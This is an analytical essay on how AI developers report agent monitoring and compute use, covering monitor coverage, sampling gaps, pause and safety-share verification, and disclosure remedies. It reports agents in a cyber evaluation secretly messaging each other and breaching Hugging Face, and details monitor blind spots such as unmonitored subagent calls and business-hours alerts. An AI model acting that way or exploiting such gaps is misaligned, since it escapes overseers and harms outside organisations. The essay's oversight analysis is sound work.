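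Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic measures oversight by how much agent activity it monitors, how long the review takes, and how often a monitor flags something. An online monitor screens every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 over the month, or nearly 700 a day. If all the decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds.

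Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave, but the rate of one in 47,000, like any count of incidents, depends on how much the monitor catches. Agents might have tried something harmful 210,000 times, with nine in ten attempts getting through. To rule that out, the company would have to plant known bad actions and publish how many the monitor stopped. This is why Charnock and colleagues ask whether developers have tested their monitors as well as whether they have any.

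A second, offline monitor examines activity afterwards to catch problems that develop slowly or across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people read about 50 of those. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the share that this monitor flags as one to two per thousand. If that is a share of transcripts, the monitor examines about 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most about one in a million.

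The full coverage applies to the online monitor, but the offline system has gaps. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, which has data up to July 15. Anthropic said most high-risk internal use was visible to its offline monitors, but it published no percentages. For some traffic, it reviewed only a 0.2% sample. That traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. At that rate, a single bad transcript has a one in 500 chance of being sampled. Sampling works much better for widespread problems, since with 700 bad transcripts the chance of catching at least one is 75%.

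Monitors can also miss traffic they are supposed to cover. When David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in March, he found a bug that left calls to subagents unreviewed. Subagents are agents that other agents start, so they are also the easiest to leave out of a count. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. METR and Redwood Research found that around 10% of the traffic OpenAI should have monitored from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A company that calculates coverage from the monitor's own records would never notice this, because traffic that bypasses the monitor is also missing from the total. The total should come from another source, such as the number of tokens the chips produced.

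Companies know less about products that run outside the company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in 2026, documents the origins, design, capabilities and safety features of 30 leading agents, using public information and emails with their developers. It finds that most developers share little about safety or evaluations. The index doesn't show how many copies of a product are running, which requires usage data from the developer.

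A developer may not know how many agents are running on its models. A customer's software might send it a thousand requests an hour, which could come from one busy agent or fifty slow ones, so tokens per model are a safer figure for customer use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used sessions instead, analysing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This finding shows more about how people steer the work than a count of agents would. But a session can last two minutes or all day, and the sample doesn't show how many sessions there were in total.

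### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In an August investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI established on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out.

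If OpenAI had published an inventory like the invented one at the start of July, outsiders would have learned that it was running over a thousand agents in a hacking test, which model it was using, how long the agents ran at a stretch, and whether anyone was watching them. A security expert might well have asked how OpenAI knew that the test network was sealed. A company-wide total would not have prompted that question, because even on a platform with 30,000 agents, an extra 1,200 would raise the count by 4%, which could happen on an ordinary busy day.

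Even an honest inventory would also have contained a serious error under "access". It would have described the agents as isolated, because OpenAI had set them up that way, and the company took a week after the attack to work out that the agents were its own. The most informative figure would have been the number of messages between agents, which should be zero if they are isolated. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents were sharing vulnerabilities weeks before the attack, but OpenAI could have reported those messages only if it had logged a channel that it didn't know existed. Network records are more promising for finding such messages than the agents' own transcripts, and OpenAI now compares the two for sensitive work.

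No published report would have arrived in time to stop the attack. Daily peaks reported monthly would have reached readers in August. A company has to rely on its own monitoring to stop a three-day attack. OpenAI says its current monitors, run on a replay of the incident, would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. It expanded that system after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the replay is an easier test than the next incident will be. Someone also has to read the alert. The attack ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside frontier training its alerts to staff work only in business hours. A fleet report should therefore state when a person is available to respond, as well as how much activity the monitors cover.

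Counts become more useful once something has gone wrong, because they let readers work out how common the problem is. Soni reports that in September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and disclosed an initial six cases. Without knowing how many agents were running, readers can't tell whether that was six among a thousand, which would be alarming, or six among several million, which might be a good record. In the Hugging Face case, METR reported that 700 of 1,200 agents took part, so the attack can't be put down to one agent in a million going astray. Those figures don't show that any such agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack, because these agents were talking to each other and one agent's idea could spread to hundreds.

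## How totals compare with detailed breakdowns

A developer can publish its compute use, or the number of models it is running, as a single total or as hundreds of separate figures. Detailed figures take more work to produce and check, and for some promises they are no more useful than a total.

A hypothetical developer's chips do 10 million H100-equivalent hours of work a week, about what 60,000 H100s can do running nonstop. At the start of a 13-week quarter, the developer promises to pause its main training run for two weeks and to use 10% of its compute for safety.

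### One quarter, reported three ways

The shortest report it could publish is the total for the quarter: 130 million H100-equivalent hours.

A detailed breakdown gives each use's share of the quarter's compute: 40% for the main training run, 20% for other capabilities research, 10% for safety and 30% for serving customers.

The longest gives two-weekly figures for each workload. Here they are in millions of hours, rounded, with one week left over at the end:

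| Workload | Weeks 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 13 | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 52 |
| Other capabilities research | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Safety research | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Models that grade answers in training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
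| Serving customers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 130 |

The developer did pause the run, in weeks 7 and 8. With 24,000 chips and no pause, the run would have used 4 million chip-hours a week, or 52 million over the 13-week quarter. The two-week pause alone would have cut that to 44 million, but the developer used about 28,000 chips in the other 11 weeks, which brought the total back up to 52 million.

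The company's total is an even worse guide to whether the run was paused. The developer gave the run's chips to experiments waiting in the queue, so the total didn't fall. The total and the quarterly shares would have been the same without a pause, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Even if the developer had left the chips idle for two weeks and never made up the time, the total would have fallen by only 6%, which a bad outage could also cause.

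The two-weekly figures show the run at zero only because the pause happened to fill one reporting period. A pause in weeks 8 and 9 would have spanned two periods and looked like a month at half speed, so weekly figures are safer for detecting a two-week pause.

The table also shows that the main run and other capabilities research add up to 12 million hours in every two-week period, including the one with the pause. This doesn't matter if the developer paused to fix a security hole in its training system, but if it paused to slow the development of more capable models, the pause didn't work. The quarterly total for capabilities work is the better figure for judging such a slowdown, because it is 78 million hours with or without the pause. Someone who looked only at the zero for the main run would wrongly conclude that development had slowed.

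Checking the safety promise requires a breakdown by category but hardly any detail about dates, so the total is useless for this. The quarterly shares show 10% for safety, so the developer seems to have kept its promise. The detailed table splits that 10% into 6% for safety research and 4% for models that grade other models' answers during training. The developer counted the graders as safety because some of them look for dishonest answers. A sceptic would count them as capabilities work and conclude that the developer fell four points short of its promise.

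Quarterly figures would have revealed this just as well as the ones published every two weeks, as long as the graders had their own line. With a single line for safety, even the two-weekly figures would have shown 10% every time. So a developer that has made both promises needs short reporting periods only for the training run and fine categories only for safety.

### When the total is the better figure

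Totals are easier to compare between companies than detailed breakdowns. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI systems do, includes how companies divide their compute as one measure, but warns that the results may not be comparable because companies organise their research differently. One company might count the compute for its grading models as safety and another might count it as part of the training run, but both would include it in their totals.

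Outsiders can also check a total against an independent estimate. A company that reported half the capacity Epoch AI had estimated for it would need to explain the difference. Outsiders have far less evidence for estimating how much of that capacity goes to safety research.

Detailed figures give readers more chances to draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose an outage, a late delivery of chips or a change of schedule makes one figure in fifty look like a broken promise. The invented developer would publish 130 figures a year, five for each of 26 periods, so readers could expect two or three false alarms a year. Shares of compute also change for reasons unrelated to a company's priorities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a more efficient method can reduce the compute an activity needs, and that the split between internal use and customers may depend heavily on the market. If a safety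 team found a way to run its experiments on half the chips, its share would fall even if it did the same amount of work.

The total is also easier to audit, because the auditor doesn't have to understand the research. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit of how much compute a cloud company has provided to each customer, using billing records, usage data and logs of which chips it allocated. The cloud company calculates each customer's total by applying the hardware method for a training run to the customer's whole account.

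The proposal is meant to catch customers who evade restrictions on AI chips, but an auditor could use the same records to confirm a developer's total. The records come from a second company, which has reason to count every hour because it bills for them, so a developer would need that company's help to understate its compute. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no such outside records, so its auditor would have to start from the number of chips and the electricity they use.

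An audit takes more work when the auditor has to split the total by purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. An auditor can check the split between training and inference mostly from machine records, but to check the hypothetical developer's 10%, she has to read about individual projects and form a view on the graders.

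### Bands that are too wide

Rules sometimes ask for a range instead of an exact number. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The official template for this summary has three size ranges for text: fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected the published summaries and found that the top band no longer distinguishes between models. It includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face with only 3 billion parameters.

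Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the arithmetic method. The large pretraining run in the earlier example, which used 50 trillion tokens, took more than 300 times as much compute, yet both developers would tick the same box. The middle band isn't much more informative, since its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit.

The template's questions about where the data came from have a similar weakness. As Maynard points out, developers state whether they used a type of source but not how much. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed text gives the same answer as one that licensed a single dataset. A compute report would have the same problem if it included a box for "conducts safety research", because every large developer could tick it.

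Some developers write more than the template requires. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, covers many more models than Maynard's collection. The lab found 80 summaries, and it lists another 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. It has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ on both, while none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta scored above D+ for usefulness. All of these companies had the same bands to choose from, so the bands can't explain the gap. Because the template's minimum is low, each company decides how much more to disclose, and the companies whose models people most want to know about have mostly stayed near the minimum.

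Bands for training compute could work much better if they were narrow and the top band were not open-ended. If each band's upper limit is about 3.2 times its lower limit (the square root of ten), the edges fall at 10²⁵, 3.2 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and so on. Two models in the same band then differ by a factor of about 3.2 at most. The edges also match the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the American ones of 10²⁶, so a reader can tell from the band alone which rules apply.

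### Publishing total compute every day

One proposal would have every large developer publish its total spending on compute about once a day, with an auditor checking the figures. Developers would report often but in broad categories: training, inference, and some further "sensible breakdowns" that the proposal does not specify.

The proposal to publish daily compute figures is designed to reveal an acceleration in compute use. The argument is that the first company to build an AI system with general human-level abilities would pour compute into it as fast as possible and try to keep this secret. Daily figures would show the rise, and rival companies would be watching because they don't want to lose. Compute is also easier to define than risk, and public companies already publish their cash flow, though quarterly rather than daily.

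The proposal does badly on the invented developer's quarter because 91 daily reports would have missed a pause that a single row for the main training run would have shown. The company would have reported about 1.4 million hours every day. Splitting training from inference wouldn't have helped, because the chips moved from a training run to research experiments, and a company could reasonably count both as training. If the chips had moved to serving customers instead, the training figure would have visibly dropped by about two thirds on the first day of the pause.

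Daily totals might miss an acceleration too. A developer whose chips are already busy can give one project more compute only by taking it from another, which leaves the total unchanged. In the most likely kind of acceleration, AI agents take over the research, and running agents counts as inference. The published figures would then show inference rising, but they would show the same thing if the company had gained more customers.

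The proposal accepts that companies would try to disguise the work as ordinary products, and relies on heavy financial and criminal penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud. But in both of these cases every published figure would be true, so the penalties would not apply. Daily totals would suit a developer that had promised to stop all training or to keep its total compute under a cap.

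### Whether detail makes people trust a report

A developer may also publish detailed figures because it hopes people will believe them. Most of the experiments test only whether detail makes a report more convincing, not whether it makes the report more accurate.

In *How Disaggregation Enhances the Credibility of Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hirst, Koonce and Venkataraman (2007) tested whether itemising companies' forecasts of their own profits made the forecasts more credible. Some forecasts gave only the profit, while others also gave the key items that add up to it. People judged the itemised forecasts more credible. Itemising also counteracted the effect of strong incentives, so it helped the managers whom readers had most reason to doubt. Hirst and colleagues attributed the gain in credibility to readers' impressions that managers had precise beliefs, that the forecast was clear,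 and that the company's financial reporting was of high quality. Only the impression of good reporting explained why itemising offset the incentives.

In a sample of about 900 real forecasts, analysts also reacted more strongly to the news in a forecast when the company had itemised it. *Disaggregating management forecasts to reduce investors' susceptibility* (2011) reports that a breakdown makes investors less likely to fixate on the headline profit. Breakdowns could help readers of compute reports in the same way, since a single safety percentage gets so much attention.

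The finding about incentives is worrying because an AI developer that has promised 10% has a strong reason to exaggerate, and a detailed table might make readers less suspicious without making the figures more accurate.

Profit forecasts also have a safeguard that compute reports lack, because the actual profit comes out within months. In a later experiment, investors punished inaccurate forecasts, and punished itemised ones more. When the profit was worse than forecast, the company lost the goodwill it had earned by itemising. Nobody will announce what share of a developer's compute actually went to safety in a given quarter. Unless an auditor establishes that share, the developer can gain credibility from a detailed breakdown that nobody checks.

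Detail can still make a report harder to fake. Amir, Einhorn and Kama (2014) observe that theories of how managers bias their accounts had mostly dealt with totals, and they extend the theory to the items that make up those totals. Intuitively, a false breakdown of compute contains more figures that other records could contradict. If the hypothetical developer had kept training through weeks 7 and 8 but reported zero, it would have had to make up 9.5 million hours of other work and keep them consistent with the rest of its records. If it published only the total, it could have skipped the pause without lying.

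### What happened when US companies had to report more detail

The best evidence that detail makes reports more informative comes from American accounting. SFAS 14 required companies to report their results by industry, but many avoided this by describing everything they did as one very broad industry. In 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued a replacement, SFAS 131, which requires companies to report results for the segments their managers use internally. Under the new rule, IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven.

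When companies switched to SFAS No. 131, they restated their final year under the old rule using the new format. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) could therefore compare two reports on the same company for the same year. Of its 2,999 companies, 22% had reported more than one segment under the old rule, and 40% did under the new one. Analysts already knew some of the newly disclosed information, but their errors in forecasting earnings fell significantly after the switch at companies whose number of segments changed.

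The more the new format revealed about transfers of resources between a company's segments, the more the company also cut those transfers in the year before its first report under the new rule. People who want compute breakdowns hope for this kind of effect, but other changes at the same companies that year could explain the cuts.

*The Shortcomings of Segment Reporting and their Impact on Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Gutsche and Rif, 2018), however, finds that analysts' forecasts are no more accurate when companies report more segments, and that their errors are smaller when companies report only a few. This may be partly because complicated companies tend to have more segments and are harder to forecast anyway. Berger and Hann largely avoid this problem by following the same companies before and after the rule change.

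The complaints about SFAS 131 would also apply to compute reporting. Each company chooses its own segments and its own measure of segment profit, so two companies in the same business can be hard to compare. The rule also let companies that defined their segments by product stop reporting earnings by region, so some gave less detail about regions while giving more about other parts of the business. A compute report based on each developer's internal categories would better reflect how the company makes decisions, but it would be harder to compare with other developers' reports.

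SFAS 131 makes companies explain any material difference between their segment figures and their company-wide accounts. A compute rule should copy this requirement. If the rows have to add up to an audited total, a developer can't leave out an embarrassing workload without padding another row or reporting a gap. Without that total, readers couldn't tell whether anything was missing, so the breakdown would be much less useful.

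These results apply best to professionals who, like stock analysts, read every report, know the company and face consequences for being wrong. A few organisations, such as Epoch AI and METR, already read AI developers' figures this way, but most people who see a table of compute figures will see it once, in a news story.

### When more explanation lowers trust

For casual readers, an experiment on student grades may be a better guide. In the 2016 paper *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied 103 people on an online course who had marked each other's essays. Software then adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or careless markers. One group saw only their final grade. Another also read a short explanation of the adjustment. A third got the explanation, the raw marks and how the software had changed them. Everyone then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust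 score from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Overall, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. Among learners who saw only the grade, those who had expected a better one trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared among learners who were given the explanation, but reappeared among those given the raw marks.

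This evidence against detail is weaker than it looks. Each group had only 30 to 39 people, and Kizilcec split each group in two. The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners closed partly because satisfied learners who read the explanation scored 0.48 lower than those who saw only their grade. Kizilcec also compared disappointed learners with satisfied ones at each level of detail, but didn't directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the system less when they saw the raw marks than when they saw the explanation alone. In another experiment, with 199 people and a university admissions algorithm, better explanations improved understanding but didn't change trust.

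A reader who expected a 10% safety share of compute and finds 6% is roughly like a disappointed learner. She might accept a paragraph on how the developer classified its grading models, but 35 more figures might only make her angrier. So a public report should probably explain the method before it gives the numbers.

But the learners who saw the raw marks may have had good reason to trust the system less. A learner who sees that her classmates gave her very different marks has learned that the grading is inconsistent. Likewise, if trust in a developer falls after it publishes a fuller report, the report may have served its purpose. A regulator who judged disclosures by how much the public trusted the companies afterwards would reward the companies that were best at reassuring people.

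### Public totals and private detail under New START

Governments have already combined totals with detailed breakdowns for nuclear weapons. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It gave each side until February 2018 to meet three limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

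The public got very little. U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) fact sheet gives three numbers for each country, and the department planned to update them every six months:

| | Limit | United States, March 2012 | Russia, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 812 | 494 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,737 | 1,492 |
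| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,040 | 881 |

The two governments gave each other far more detail. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons limited by the treaty. Each side had to send its first version within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and then report changes as they happened, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. After 60 days, each side could send inspectors to check the data.

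Outside experts were disappointed with the public figures but could still draw some conclusions from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* subtracted the 521 deployed from Russia's first total of 865 and concluded that Russia had 344 out of service, mostly launchers for retired missiles. Each side could also publish more about its own forces. Defense Daily reported that the United States broke down its totals by type of missile and bomber in 2017.

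The public could check the main promise from three totals because the promise was about those totals. By September 2020 the United States had 675 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,457 warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, according to the U.S. State Department, and anyone could see that this was within the limits. The totals were comparable because both countries used the same counting rules, including odd ones such as counting each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. They were also believable, because the United States would have had to get a false total past Russian inspectors who had the detailed list.

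An AI developer could use the same arrangement, with totals for the public and the two-weekly table for an outside assessor. It would work best for the number of chips a developer has, since inspectors can count chips as they do missiles, and both stay in place for months. It would work less well for how the developer uses them, because it can move 24,000 chips from a training run to experiments in an afternoon, and twice-yearly totals would miss the change. A developer that wants to publish only totals should therefore make promises about totals, such as a cap on the H100-equivalent hours it spends on capabilities research each quarter.

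New START was also an exchange between two governments of similar strength, each of which disclosed its own secrets to get the other's. An assessor has nothing comparable to offer a developer, so it has less leverage if the developer stops providing data. Even between the two governments, the exchange broke down when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

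## What detailed figures give away and how to limit it

A table of compute use for every two weeks can show whether a developer kept its promises, but rivals and anyone planning to steal its models can also read the table. Some figures give away much more than others, so a developer that wants to withhold a figure should be able to name the harm that publishing it would do.

### Which figures cause which harm

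The split of compute among uses is the most commercially sensitive figure. Charnock and colleagues warn that it can reveal a company's research strategy, or a new pretraining run long before the model's release. Outsiders already infer strategy from much coarser figures. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at all three. In considering what the differences among them might mean, it suggested that a company at the frontier has to spend heavily on experiments to find out which of its many plausible ideas work. If a company published how much compute it used for each type of experiment, a rival could see which ideas had worked, because those would get more chips.

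Written descriptions can give away more than numbers. But the 30 project descriptions Dean and Larsen propose cover only non-capabilities research, so a company would have to describe its best ideas for improving its models only if it had mislabelled them.

Charnock and colleagues say rivals might speed up their own automated research if a company's figures show compute shifting from customers to internal use. The same figures could also slow a race. Dean and Larsen think competitors might follow a company that reports slowing down, in a "race to the top", if they can trust its report. Anthropic's single week of figures is far too little to test either prediction. The public most needs these figures from a company that is accelerating, but that company also has the most reason to fear publishing them.

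Attackers would learn more from figures about safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed that it reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some internal traffic, and OpenAI has disclosed that its alerts outside frontier training reach staff only in business hours. Anyone judging the companies' oversight needs to know this, but it would also help someone planning to steal a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards from alignment practices, the methods that shape how a model behaves. Publishing alignment practices rarely exposes a weakness, whereas details of a particular monitor may show how to get past it. A list of chips by data centre similarly shows a saboteur where the largest training run is. Readers don't need locations to judge a pause in training or the share of compute used for safety, though an auditor counting chips does.

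Disclosing even the type of chip is awkward for some developers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were used. These companies can get such chips only by renting or smuggling them, so an honest hardware entry might draw investigators' attention. That risk is hardly a reason to let a developer leave the entry blank.

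Disclosure can also bring bad publicity, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish whatever they find. This risk applies more to incident counts than to compute figures, because a company has to log its chips anyway but can choose how hard to look for misbehaviour.

### Antitrust limits on exchanging figures

Competitors that share figures with each other also take a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a bare agreement to limit output whatever its purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown in AI development could count as one.

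Compute reports could weaken the companies' legal position. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a joint pause credible, such as notifying one another and verifying compliance, also help prove that the companies had an agreement. If OpenAI sent Anthropic weekly reports to show it had stopped training, those reports could become evidence against both. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed safety test could still halt another's work. A company that pauses by itself has little to worry about because it has agreed to nothing, so publishing figures about its own decision should be much safer than exchanging figures with competitors.

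Exchanging information can be a legal problem even if nobody has agreed to slow down. The American government sued Agri Stats, which compiles detailed reports for meat producers, over the effects of the exchange itself. Mondaq, a legal news site, says the agencies rarely pursue this theory and that the proposed settlement probably shows how they will treat exchanges in forthcoming guidance.

*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to presume that an information exchange is lawful if the information is old enough, sufficiently aggregated and not strategic. It proposes that they start by restoring the "safety zone" from their 1996 policy statements on healthcare. The zone protected surveys that were run by a third party and used data more than three months old from at least five providers, with no provider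 accounting for more than a quarter of any figure.

Figures that met these conditions would be almost useless for checking a promise. An average over five developers, published three months late, wouldn't show which of them had kept training through a pause. Companies that want to prove something about themselves are better off sending separate figures to an auditor or a regulator. Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because developers who obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring.

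### Finding a secret run by subtraction

Totals can also give away more than a developer intends. Suppose a developer reports every two weeks how many H100-equivalent hours it has used for capabilities research since January 1, without ever mentioning individual runs. The last column below isn't in its reports, but anyone can calculate it by subtracting each total from the next. Figures are in millions of hours.

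| Report up to | Total since January 1 | Added in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | 63 | 12 |
| March 29 | 82 | 19 |
| April 12 | 108 | 26 |
| April 26 | 134 | 26 |
| May 10 | 160 | 26 |
| May 24 | 186 | 26 |
| June 7 | 212 | 26 |
| June 21 | 227 | 15 |

Ordinary research uses 12 million H100-hours every two weeks. In the two weeks to April 12, another run used an additional 14 million, or 1 million a day, which is about 42,000 H100s running continuously. In the two weeks before that, it used 7 million, which is seven days' use at the same rate, so it started on March 23. A rival could know all this by April 12, when the run still has more than eight weeks to go.

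The June 21 report shows that the run used 3 million chip-hours in the previous two weeks, so it ended on June 10, after 80 days and 80 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to pass the American thresholds.

Real figures would be messier. If ordinary research varied by 2 million hours from one report to the next, the start date would be uncertain by about two days either way. If the developer had taken the run's chips from its other experiments, the total wouldn't have changed, and the run couldn't have been detected by subtraction.

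### What each remedy costs in evidence

**Delay** preserves the most evidence. With a six-month delay, the April 12 figure would come out in mid-October, four months after the run ended. It would be just as useful for checking whether the developer kept a promise in April, but too late for anyone to act on a broken one. The delay should last a fixed time, because a developer that could wait until it released the model might never have to publish the figures for a model it kept in-house. Delay does little to protect the location of a data centre or details of safeguards that are still in use.

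**Rounding** cannot hide the start of the run without also hiding a pause, because starting the run and pausing it for two weeks change the figure by the same 14 million hours. Rounded to the nearest 10 million hours, the last column would read 10, 20, 30, and a rival would still see that something had started. Coarser rounding would hide both changes. Rounding does little harm to a figure like the "roughly 30,000" agents in Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, unless the company has promised to stay below 30,000.

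**Ranges** withhold almost nothing readers need if they end at the limit the developer promised. A developer that has promised to run at most 2,000 copies of a new model could publish "2,000 or fewer" for each day. Readers would have all the evidence they need to judge whether it kept the promise, without learning whether the number was 50 or 1,950. The developer also needs to explain what varies within the range. Scripps News gave Anthropic's 6% and 12% as a range, though they were probably separate figures with different denominators.

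An **index** gives each figure relative to a base period. If the two weeks to March 15 count as 100, the next two reports show 158 and 217, and the last shows 125. The index still reveals the dates of the run, and it hides the run's size only until someone learns one absolute figure. Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres into about 1.7 million chips. If OpenAI then reported that 64% of its compute went to capabilities research, outsiders could estimate that share at around 1.1 million chips. A developer therefore has to consider everything it publishes together, including what it tells investors, when deciding how to limit what its figures reveal.

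An index also can't show whether a run passed a legal threshold or which of two companies uses more compute. Its values depend on the base period. If the developer used the two weeks to April 12 instead, ordinary research would count as 46, and a return to normal in June would look like a drastic slowdown. The developer should therefore have to name the base period in advance.

How much useful information is lost by **merging categories** depends on what readers want to check. If the chips for a training run came from serving customers, combining customer use and capabilities research into one figure would hide the run. It would also hide the shift of compute into research, which matters to people worried about AI progress accelerating. But a developer that has promised a share of its compute to safety needs to report only three figures: safety, work that serves both safety and capabilities,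 and everything else.

**Confidential delivery** keeps all the detail, but the public has to trust the recipient's account of it. Sharing sensitive information with policymakers also makes leaks more likely, according to a 2024 paper on governing AI through compute that Tom's Hardware summarises in *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. Lifland nevertheless considers verification essential and public release less so.

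Anthropic's delayed pretraining run shows where a confidential filing would have helped. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the start had moved from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This told rivals the month the run would start, so Anthropic can't have thought the information very damaging. But as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date. If Anthropic had filed that date with an outside assessor in the summer, competitors would have learned nothing and the public would have had some evidence that the delay was real.

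The rule for choosing among the remedies is to blur only what the claim doesn't depend on.

| Claim | Must stay exact | Can be blurred | Public form |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable the strongest model is | Rough size of the run | Dates within the run | Narrow band, soon after training ends |
| How fast capabilities are growing | Ratio between periods | Absolute amounts | Index with a base period named in advance, alongside test scores |
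| A run was paused | Dates | Size of the run | The run's weekly compute as a percentage of its normal level, after a short delay |
| A stated share goes to safety | Safety and mixed work | All other uses | Quarterly percentages, with other uses merged |
| Internal use stays within limits | Whether each daily peak was under the limit | The number itself | A yes or no for each day |

A developer that announces a pause has already revealed that the run exists, so publishing weekly percentages gives away little more than the dates. Some details, such as the planned start of a run or the weak points of a monitor, are useless when made less precise, so developers should share them with an assessor in confidence.

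### How open developers should be

Charnock and colleagues think that giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted outsiders would deal with most of the risks. They would delay some items briefly, publish compute allocation in normalised form, and keep figures that can't be summarised, such as GPU-hours, for private reports. They often argue from precedents, such as OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding agent to debug a training run, and Anthropic's sharing of internal documents with METR. But companies chose to make these disclosures, presumably because they stood to lose little, so the precedents don't show that companies would lose as little from the disclosures they avoid.

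AI 2040, a plan built around an agreement between the United States and China, goes much further. It would make nearly all frontier research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. Only the models' parameters, much of the training data and a few other items would stay secret. Training and experiments would take place in special data centres that could send out only about a megabyte of data a second, and every byte sent would be copied to a public database. The parameters of a large model might fill a terabyte, which would take more than eleven days to send at that speed. The plan intends algorithms to leave the data centres, and one could be sent in a second.

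The main reason for the plan is that governments would otherwise have to regulate AI on the advice of the companies they regulate, since few others would know enough. With open research, any expert could check a company's argument that its system is safe, and many more people could work on alignment. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors would get it the same day. Training a model with a hidden loyalty to its makers would be much harder too.

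The plan accepts that algorithms would reach covert projects. Its very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if auditors inside a closed site released redacted reports, and 14% if researchers couldn't leave the site or send anything out. Full openness should therefore be compared with the 47% or the 14%, not with zero. The plan's main defence is that the agreement would also limit how many new algorithms anyone discovers. Without an agreement, that defence no longer applies, and the leaked methods go to companies that are free to use them at full speed. The plan also concedes that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing research if they couldn't hide the results.

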